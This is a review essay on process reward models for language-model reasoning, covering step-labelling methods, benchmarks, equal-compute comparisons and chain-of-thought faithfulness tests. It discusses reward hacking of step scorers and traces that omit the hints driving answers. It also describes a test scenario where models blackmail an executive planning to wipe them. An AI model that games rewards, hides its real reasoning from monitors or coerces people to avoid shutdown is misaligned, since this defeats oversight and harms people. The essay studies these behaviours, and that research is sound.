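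Suppose a group finds wrong steps in 12% of a closed model's summaries in March and 8% in September. The model may have improved, the summariser may have started to leave out more, or the provider may have added a filter. The group cannot tell which, and by the following March the original model may no longer be available.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. For example, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can rerun the comparison. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that problems like these make closed models unsuitable for most research whose conclusions are meant to hold beyond the particular runs.

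Michaelov and colleagues also object that a customer tests a whole product rather than the language model alone. Hidden instructions, filters, search tools and the method of picking each token all affect the output, and an outsider cannot separate their effects from the model's. Finally, the interface does not provide information that many tests need, including internal states and, in most cases, the probability of a token the researcher chooses.

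They do accept some uses:

- showing that a system can do something at all, or setting an unstable upper mark for more open models to aim at;
- generating solutions that someone can check independently, such as mathematical proofs;
- studying how people respond to the products they actually use, and what harm those products can cause.

By this standard, one right answer with a wrong step in its visible working is good evidence that a closed model can produce such a solution, but showing how often it does so takes more evidence. Michaelov and colleagues think that evaluations of closed models could in principle become reliable if providers let researchers choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable period and gave credible assurances about both. They knew of no provider that did so. Recording the model version and the date helps a little, mainly because later readers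 can then tell when not to expect the same behaviour.

This standard is strict, and it weakens some interface studies more than others. If a researcher changes one thing in a prompt and runs both versions on the same day, both probably reach the same model, so an update is unlikely to explain a large difference between the results. The finding may still no longer apply once the model is retired. Open weights solve the versioning problem because a researcher can keep a copy of the model.

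Outside researchers who see only answers and summaries cannot check developers' own measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) observes that developers compute their scores for legibility, faithfulness and monitoring from the raw traces, so a third party without those traces cannot reproduce them. Academic work has a milder form of the problem. Yeadon and colleagues published their code and labels but not the models' solutions. A label that places the first error at step seven is of little use without the solution, and asking the same model again would probably produce a different solution.

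### What an interface still allows

Many interfaces let the customer set how much a model reasons before it answers. A researcher can ask the same question at several settings and measure how accuracy and cost change, without seeing the reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, designed paired comparisons of this kind using 198 difficult science questions. They warn that a shorter trace doesn't prove that the model reasoned more efficiently, because it may only have stopped sooner.

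In the human rights study, the third prompt setting produced the most hidden reasoning and the second used the fewest tokens overall. But the third setting also had a higher reasoning effort, so researchers cannot use the token count to separate the effect of the wording from that of the effort. OpenAI, which has access to its own models' traces, found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Outside researchers can measure the accuracy gained from longer thinking, but not the gain in monitorability.

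Closed models can also serve as step checkers, since the researcher supplies the text. Yeadon and colleagues took their physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of very hard questions, and asked eight models to find the first false step in each of the 237 solutions. These are the results for five of them when they had no reference answer:

| Checker | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Average of the two |
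|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Grok 4.3 (closed) | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50% in the last column. DeepSeek's model flagged nearly every solution, so it caught nearly all the faulty ones. Identifying the exact step with the error was much harder, and the eight models did so for only 26% of the faulty solutions on average. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was wrong. Some of the models' apparent failures therefore reflect uncertain labels.

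A checker that does well in physics may do badly in other subjects. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade open-weight models' analyses of computer code for security flaws. The jury was given the raw traces, the code, the final answers and the reference answers. It graded one 14-billion-parameter model's analyses correctly 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three open-weight models, it identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, all three jurors accepted a claim that embedded null characters would cause a memory overflow, although the functions all stop at the first null character. Anyone who plans to train a PRM on a closed model's grades should first test that model against experts in the same subject.

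Changing the prompt can show what a checker relies on. Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong answers and gave seven of the checkers a "known correct" reference answer. This reference was sometimes the true answer and sometimes the solution's own wrong answer, while the solutions stayed the same. With the false reference, the share of faulty solutions the checkers flagged fell by 66 percentage points on average. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of them with no reference and 19% with the false one.

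The false reference also led checkers to accept solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a checker working without a reference had named the exact step where the solution went wrong. Checkers later passed 98 of these solutions as sound when given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true answer. When sound solutions came with a false reference that contradicted them, the share that checkers flagged rose by 58 points, and in most of the new cases the checker blamed a step in the middle of the working.

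Yeadon and colleagues ran this experiment later than the first one and could not rule out unannounced updates to some of the models in between. But an update is unlikely to explain such large shifts, and all seven checkers, including open-weight ones, moved in the same direction.

The result matters for anyone who buys step labels from a closed model. If the labeller sees the reference answer, its step labels will partly reflect whether the final answer matched, and a PRM trained on them will be partly outcome-supervised. Wrong reference answers are also common enough to matter. Yeadon and colleagues found faults in 16 of the 99 they reviewed closely. A research group can hide the answer from its labeller, or swap the answers on a small sample and count how many step labels change.

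## What has been learned about process rewards on open-weight models?

With open weights, a researcher can read every raw trace, stop it after any step, sample new continuations and train the model on step scores. Researchers have used this access to build process reward models (PRMs) that are fairly good at finding mistakes in written mathematics. They have not shown that, with the same amount of computing, rewarding steps produces a more accurate model than rewarding final answers.

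### The models researchers use

A few model families serve as the field's standard instruments, and their developers disclose different amounts.

| Models | What researchers get | What they don't get |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero | Weights and a detailed account of the training procedure | Training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Weights in many sizes, including base models; the Qwen team's own PRMs | Training data and intermediate checkpoints |
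| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Weights in two sizes | The base models, training data and intermediate checkpoints |
| Ai2's Olmo 3 Think | Weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints | A model as capable as the strongest open-weight ones |

The open-weight models of 2026, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, are more capable than these but no more fully disclosed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most publicly released frontier models come without their datasets or training pipeline, and that running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise.

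Cost helps explain why many of the experiments below use models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, often from the Qwen family. Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data the Qwen models were trained on, so researchers cannot rule out that it included some of the test problems.

### Labelling steps by finishing the solution

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to get them from answers, which a program can check. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues used a second language model, the completer, in place of human labellers. The completer takes a partial solution that ends with the step in question and writes *N* different continuations. Then a program compares each continuation's answer with the known one. The step gets one of two labels:

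*soft label* = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / *N*

*hard label* = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical example, the completer writes eight continuations of the faulty first step of the bakery problem, "4 × 12 = 46". Five carry the 46 forward correctly and answer $52. Two make the second mistake, 46 − 20 = 28, and so reach the right answer of $56. One corrects the multiplication and also answers $56. Three of the eight reach the right answer, so the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, the same hard label a correct step would get.

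Sampling more continuations makes this problem worse for hard labels. If a completer has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one of four continuations succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeds 57% of the time. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a sound step can be labeled 0 because every continuation fails. If the completer has a 20% chance of finishing correctly from a sound step, all eight continuations fail 17% of the time.

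Wang and colleagues checked their method against 160 steps they had labelled by hand. With four continuations and a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels were right, and accuracy fell as they added more continuations. The steps came from grade-school problems, on which a completer that starts from a correct step rarely fails.

The resulting PRM was useful all the same. The team used it to reward each step while training Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, and compared it with an outcome-supervised reward model:

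| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Step rewards from the PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The outcome reward in this test came from a learned model that predicts whether an answer is correct. Verifiable-reward training instead uses a program that checks answers against a known correct one. That is a stronger baseline, so these gains don't show that step rewards would outperform it.

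The new PRM was also better at picking solutions to MATH problems than a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the new PRM having four times as much training data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, whose writing differs from that of open models. A PRM thus seems to work best on solutions like those it was trained on, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train one on solutions from open models and use it on closed ones.

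### Finding the mistake and picking the answer

For several years, researchers judged PRMs mainly by the accuracy of the solutions the PRMs picked. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether PRMs could find mistakes. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to math problems from four sources, ranging from grade school to olympiad level. A model has to identify the first wrong step in each solution or mark every step as correct.

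Experts with doctoral-level mathematics provided the reference labels. The team dropped a solution if three out of five experts could not agree on it, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The hardest cases are therefore probably missing.

Each model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones, so a model that does well on only one of the two gets a low score. For example, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the first error in 4.0% of the faulty solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets, and passed 95.0% of the sound ones. Its F1 score was 7.7, whereas a plain average would have been about 50.

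The experts also found that many solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, more often on harder problems. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

In January 2025, the Qwen team compared ways of labelling steps by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). They measured each version's F1 score on ProcessBench and its accuracy at picking the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems. The judge in the third row is Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that read the solutions and marked each step.

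| Source of the step labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Of the four process reward models (PRMs) compared, the one trained on human labels was best at finding errors and used the least data. It also generalized best to olympiad problems, although its training set, PRM800K, covers only MATH problems. But it was worse at picking among eight solutions than two of the three PRMs trained on automatic labels, and none of the four matched a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

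Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. A PRM should give such a solution a low score, but doing so hurts its result on a test that checks only answers. Tuning a PRM on that test therefore pushes it towards judging answers. Four of the public PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

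To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. In their first test, about 40% of the data survived this filter, and a PRM trained on that part found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They then used the same filter to train PRMs with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, which they released. These scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench and picked solutions with 67.6% and 69.3% accuracy.

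Even these PRMs missed many of the errors that an outcome check cannot catch. On solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the 7-billion-parameter PRM located the error 53.9% of the time and the larger one 58.1%. Step labels also added little when the models were used to pick answers. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter outcome-supervised reward model reached 68.9%, 0.4 points below the PRM of the same size.

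General models not trained as PRMs can do better. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small closed reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to check each solution. Among the open-weight models they prompted, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, scored highest at 71.5.

These scores may not carry over to reasoning models' raw traces. ProcessBench's solutions average five to nine steps, and a language model had already divided them into steps of similar size. A raw trace can be far longer and contain abandoned attempts, repeated checks and half-finished sentences. Subject matter is another limit. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) used two PRMs whose step labels covered only mathematics. Both beat outcome-supervised reward models on MATH problems, but each did better than them on only one of the other two subjects, science questions and programming, and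 worse on the other.

### Rewarding progress

A PRM trained on continuations can give a bad step a high score because the steps before it were good. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 2 of 8 attempts from the question alone, in 6 of 8 after the first step, and in 5 of 8 after the second. The second step reduced the chance of success, but its soft label is still 0.625.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose scoring the change instead:

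*progress of a step* = (chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it).

The first step now scores +0.5 and the second −0.125. During training, each score is multiplied by a fixed weight and added to the outcome reward.

The chance of success must be measured using a separate model, called the prover. If the model in training served as its own prover, the extra reward would produce the same update as the outcome reward alone. A very strong prover can succeed from almost any position and a very weak one fails from almost any position, so in both cases every step scores close to zero. A useful prover lies between these extremes and can be weaker than the model it helps to train.

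Setlur and colleagues trained scorers of this kind for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When the scorers guided a search for solutions, accuracy was over 8% better than when an outcome-supervised reward model ranked finished solutions, and the search was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. When the scorers provided rewards in training, accuracy was over 6% better and training needed five to six times fewer samples. Earlier automatic PRMs had improved accuracy by only 1–2%.

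The training result is impressive, but using fewer samples doesn't necessarily mean using less computing power, because producing the scorer's training data requires finishing many partial solutions. As in the Math-Shepherd experiment, the comparison was with a learned outcome model.

Progress rewards also differ in purpose from the process supervision OpenAI described in 2023, which it argued rewards reasoning that humans endorse. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer, and that a reward should encourage any step that helps. This may well raise accuracy more, but it weakens much of the safety argument for supervising steps, because humans may not endorse the steps being rewarded.

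### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

It is possible to train a step scorer without labelling any steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts with two copies of a language model and trains one of them to tell right answers from wrong ones. The reward for a step is

*r<sub>t</sub>* = β log [ π(*y<sub>t</sub>*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y<sub>t</sub>*) ],

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the step, π is the probability that the trained copy gives it after the preceding text, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability from the untrained copy, and β sets the scale. These rewards add up to a single reward for the whole solution. Training makes that total high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest, and the steps get their shares automatically.

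Suppose β = 1, and the untrained copy gives "4 × 12 = 48" a probability of 0.5 while the trained copy gives it 0.8. The reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the probability of "4 × 12 = 46" falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the reward is about −1.61. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) applies the method to machine translation. It derives each reward by subtracting the expected total before a step from the expected total after it, so the reward is close in form to a progress reward.

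*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trained process reward models (PRMs) without step labels, using 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and found that adding step labels brought no improvement. However, these PRMs seem poor at finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs of this kind, which scored about 31 on ProcessBench and picked solutions less accurately than a majority vote.

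PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses the same idea in reinforcement learning. It derives step rewards from outcome labels during the training run and combines them with the outcome reward (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). The reward model can therefore keep learning from the policy's new solutions, which makes it harder to exploit than a fixed PRM.

PRIME's developers reported that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 15.1% on average across several reasoning benchmarks. The baseline was the same model before reinforcement learning, so part of the gain comes from the outcome reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME only applies to tasks whose outcome is simply right or wrong.

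### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale.
- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

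DeepSeek concluded that a process reward model can help to rank finished solutions or guide a search, but that its benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning don't justify the extra computation. It gave no figures for the failed attempts, so outsiders can only check its reasons against later experiments.

Defining a step is difficult but manageable in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that some models put a paragraph break after every fragment while others put several inferences in one paragraph, so they had to reformat all the solutions before anyone could label them. The Qwen team's comparison supports DeepSeek's doubts about automatic labels, at least for labels based on continuations alone.

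The evidence on reward hacking is even stronger. Many training methods add up the scores of a solution's steps, so a model can make up for a bad step by writing several safe ones. If a PRM scores three steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the total is 2.0, and two more easy steps at 0.9 raise it to 3.8. A method called PURE uses the lowest score instead, so the extra steps don't raise the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another defence, rewarding only changes in the score. The rewards then add up to the last score minus the first, however many steps the model writes, and the best strategy is still to get the answer right.

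The same guide rates outcome reward models as easier to hack than PRMs, which may be true when both are learned models. But DeepSeek's alternative was a program that compares answers, and *VeriGate* notes that this kind of outcome reward is hard to hack as long as the checker is trustworthy.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained models to edit videos over many steps. Training on outcomes alone raised the overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a process reward model (PRM) with a constant weight lowered the score on every type of task but one, which the paper links to reward hacking and a fall in completed tasks. Gradually reducing the PRM's weight during training raised the score to 0.447. Step scores may be most useful early in training, before the model learns to exploit them.

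### Graders that reason before they score

The PRMs described so far read a step and output a number. Newer ones are reasoning models themselves, and write out an analysis before they give a score. *ScalePRM* (2025) compared several rewards by the trained model's average accuracy on MATH and two years of AIME:

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only judgments by a learned model | 33.5% |
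| PRM that scores steps directly | 34.0% |
| Program that checks the true answer | 38.0% |
| PRM that reasons before scoring | 41.1% |

The direct PRM barely beat the learned outcome model and lost to the program, which fits DeepSeek's experience. The reasoning PRM beat all the others, even though its training data did not include true answers. This is among the best results for process rewards, but the lead over the program is small. It amounts to about three problems, since each AIME has 30 problems and one problem is worth about 1.1 points of this average. A PRM that writes an analysis of every solution also needs far more computing power than a program that compares two answers.

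DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning when it worked on mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps, or 0 if fatally flawed. Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

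A verifier could still earn this reward if it gave a bad proof the right score but invented the problems it listed. The team therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. With its feedback, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier also assigned those quality scores.

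The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. After each proof, this model assessed its own work, and that assessment made up 24% of the reward, so that admitting a flaw earned more reward than falsely claiming success. As the proofs improved, the team retrained the verifier on the ones that were hardest to judge. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier and the meta-verifier replaced human labels entirely.

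The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts assessed the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own verifier. The results took a lot of computing. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in all, before the first of up to 16 rounds of improvement.

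DeepSeekMath-V2 mostly avoids the problems DeepSeek listed for R1 rather than solving them. It gives each proof a single score, so nobody has to define a step, and the team accepted the extra work of retraining the verifier. This is process supervision in that it rewards sound reasoning, but the score doesn't identify which lines raised or lowered it. The result is good evidence that rewarding reasoning works where no outcome check exists. It doesn't compare process rewards with outcome rewards, because a proof has no final answer to check.

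### Results at equal computing cost

Researchers have kept improving step rewards in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a PRM to track whether a step breaks the line of reasoning or repairs it. Reasoning models often correct themselves, so this suits them better than the older convention of treating every step after the first mistake as wrong. The paper reports consistent gains over other PRMs when used to choose solutions and to train models.

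Despite these gains, the computing power might have helped more if used elsewhere. *PRPO* (2026), for example, used a 7-billion-parameter PRM running on eight high-end GPUs to score solutions from models as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful public test of this question. GRPO, the training method described in the first section, compares each attempt with the others in its group. The team cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and rewarded each segment for how much it changed the estimated chance of success. After the same number of training updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with outcome rewards alone.

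But the continuations took up 91% of all the text generated. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, outcome-only training made 584 updates and training with the step reward made 50. The table shows how Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on held-out MATH problems compared with outcome-only training at the same token budget. The last two rows are for a method that uses less compute, in which a small add-on called a critic predicts the chance of success from the model's activations.

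| Step reward | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| Critic, rewarding the change in predicted success | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Critic, subtracting predicted success from the final reward | +0.7 points | −0.7 points |

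The gaps are smaller for training time because a GPU can generate continuations in large batches, and the model doesn't train on them. A separate experiment allowed longer solutions and gave four kinds of continuation-based reward as much time as outcome-only training, but none did better. The two closest trailed by 1.1 points, and for one of them the difference could be due to chance.

Giving the step reward more weight made results worse. A high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, even at an equal number of updates. The reward still pointed in almost exactly the direction that should have raised accuracy, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the model was over-optimising it.

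They also show how easily a small gain can mislead. Choosing practice problems that the model solves about half the time raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points at equal tokens, but outcome-only training with a better-tuned learning rate came within half a point of that. Reported gains of one or two points from a PRM are suspect for the same reason.

In the best public evidence, which comes from models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, process rewards do not beat outcome rewards at equal compute. Singh and colleagues found that process rewards scored 8 to 10 points lower at equal tokens on three Qwen3 models of this size, with three runs each. In their 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared by number of updates, no step reward did better than the average outcome-only run.

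VinePPO, an earlier method that Singh and colleagues cite, provides some evidence on the other side. It also estimates the value of steps from continuations. With a different training recipe, it reached the peak accuracy of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in as little as a third of the time, and it outperformed GRPO. Singh and colleagues tested an adaptation of VinePPO but did not reproduce its recipe.

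Their experiments also measured only the accuracy of final answers. The 2022 DeepMind study found that two training methods could produce similarly accurate answers but very different rates of wrong steps. A step reward that led to less accurate answers might still have made the reasoning sounder, but nobody has published a test of this at equal cost.

These experiments also did not involve long reasoning. Solutions in the main tests were at most 768 tokens long, and the Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off. In a trace of many thousands of tokens, a single reward for the whole attempt gives much less information about which step helped, so step rewards might help more, although each continuation would also take more compute. The experiments were also much smaller in scale. According to *Predictable GRPO* (2026), DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, about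 68 times as many as Singh and colleagues used for all 1,668 of their runs.

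## What do open weights reveal about whether the written steps drive the answer?

Rewarding the steps of a trace improves a model's reasoning only if those steps help determine the answer. In the bakery problem, a model might settle on $56 before it writes anything and then write a tidy derivation. A PRM would score the derivation highly, and training on that score could make tidy derivations more common without changing how the model gets to $56. Most experiments on step rewards can't rule this out because they measured only final answers.

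### Hints that the trace leaves out

One test requires raw traces but not weights. In 2025, an Anthropic team led by Yanda Chen put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether models acknowledged using them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applies this method to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The researcher asks each question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced the answer, and a judge model then checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The six kinds of hint include a professor's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and a claim that the model chose that option in an earlier conversation.

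In the Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

The 12 models Young tested acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference may come from his more explicit hints, his judge's broader definition of acknowledgment, and a possible update to the model by its provider. The rate also depends on the judging method. Across the 10,276 influenced cases, it was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 82.6% with a keyword search backed by three other models. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%, respectively.

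A single percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret. Comparisons within one study are safer, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other language models do.

### Hints that work through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mislabels incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace compresses a computation spread across the whole network into a few sentences, so it will omit some influences even if everything in it is accurate. For process supervision, the omission matters less than whether the hint affects the answer through the written steps or bypasses them.

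To separate the two routes, Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis. The model writes one trace for the original question and another for the question with the hint. The researchers then mix questions and traces, and compare the probability *P* that the model gives the hinted answer:

*direct effect* = *P*(hinted question, original trace) − *P*(original question, original trace)

*indirect effect* = *P*(original question, hinted trace) − *P*(original question, original trace).

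Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and trace. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.25. Keeping the original question but swapping in the trace generated with the hint raises it to 0.40. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so more of the hint's influence passes through the trace, even if the trace never mentions the hint.

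The main experiments used two Llama models and a Gemma model, all open-weight, with 3 to 8 billion parameters and not trained as reasoning models. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was statistically significant for every model and every set of questions. When the metadata gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the model took the answer from the metadata and justified it afterwards. One reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, differed in that the traces it wrote under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely when the team paired them with the original question.

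Zaman and Srivastava also replaced whole traces with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer for more than 20% of the traces classed as unfaithful in the hint test, and in one setting for 60%. In another test, researchers trained the model to forget a single step and then asked the question again without a trace. They included a trace only if the model originally gave the same answer without it. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of these traces contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Because the model could already reach its answer without the trace, this result shows that the answer depends on something the model knows, which the written step may merely repeat.

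When sampled 16 times, the Gemma model acknowledged the professor's opinion at least once in almost 90% of cases, but extra samples made little difference for the other kinds of hint. This supports the argument about incompleteness but helps annotators little, because they normally read one trace. The judge in these experiments was also poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall. The results of the three-dots and forgetting tests held up when the team kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

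### Replacing a sentence and sampling again

The remaining tests change the trace or the model's internal values, so each requires a different kind of access.

| Test | What the researcher does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Adds a hint and reads the trace | Raw traces |
| Resampling | Removes a sentence and has the model continue from that point many times | Raw traces and control over sampling |
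| Mediation analysis | Pairs a question with another question's trace | Raw traces, control over sampling and token probabilities |
| Attention blocking | Prevents later text from drawing on one sentence | Weights |
| Probing | Predicts the answer from the model's internal values | Activations |
| Steering | Changes the internal values while the model writes | Activations and the power to alter them |

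Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. At every sentence, they cut the trace and sampled 100 continuations without that sentence, then compared the answers with those from continuations that kept it. They counted only continuations in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning, because the model often writes the same thing again. The importance of a sentence is

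*importance* = D<sub>KL</sub>(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence),

where D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. If replacing a sentence lowers the chance of the right answer from 80% to 20%, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is 0.83. If it lowers the chance from 80% to 75%, the importance is 0.007.

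Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier work were more important than those in which it calculated or recalled facts. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three bits. In the 13th sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and the chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rises sharply. That decision largely determines the calculations that follow, though they are still necessary.

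An older test, in which the model is interrupted and has to answer immediately, doesn't show the importance of this sentence because the model hasn't done the calculations yet. Across the 20 traces, calculations ranked as the most important sentences on that test.

This is a problem for ordinary PRMs. The decision to convert to decimal is hardly a claim an annotator could mark wrong, yet it changed the outcome more than the arithmetic did. The progress rewards from the previous section fit this finding better because they score a step by how much it changes the chance of success.

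Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average trace in this study had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so resampling every sentence 100 times would take about 14,400 continuations. If each were as long as the text it replaced, they would total roughly 30 million tokens, more than twice what Singh and colleagues allowed for an entire training run in their equal-token comparison.

### Edits that the model would never make

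Researchers can also write their own replacement for a step. In 2023, an Anthropic team cut Claude's reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. According to Young, the effect of these edits on the answers varied substantially by task. But an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. The model may ignore or correct a strange sentence, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the trace has no influence.

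*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection with a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The team inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. They wrote some by hand and took others from different traces. They also sampled the model's own continuations at that point and kept those with the intended meaning.

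Inserting sentences from outside the trace changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences the model generated in place had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. So when a handwritten edit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the trace doesn't matter, at least for decisions like this one.

The pattern differed on MATH problems. The table shows how often an inserted sentence had no visible effect on the text just after it.

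| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect in the blackmail scenario | No effect on MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Another trace by the same model | 27.6% | 22.5% |
| Sampled in place | 11.4% | 32.3% |

Models rarely ignored handwritten sentences in mathematics, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context. The objection is therefore weaker for mathematics, where researchers do most process supervision. Sampling in place is also impractical for rare steps. If a model writes "4 × 12 = 46" once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who wants to know what happens next will have to insert it.

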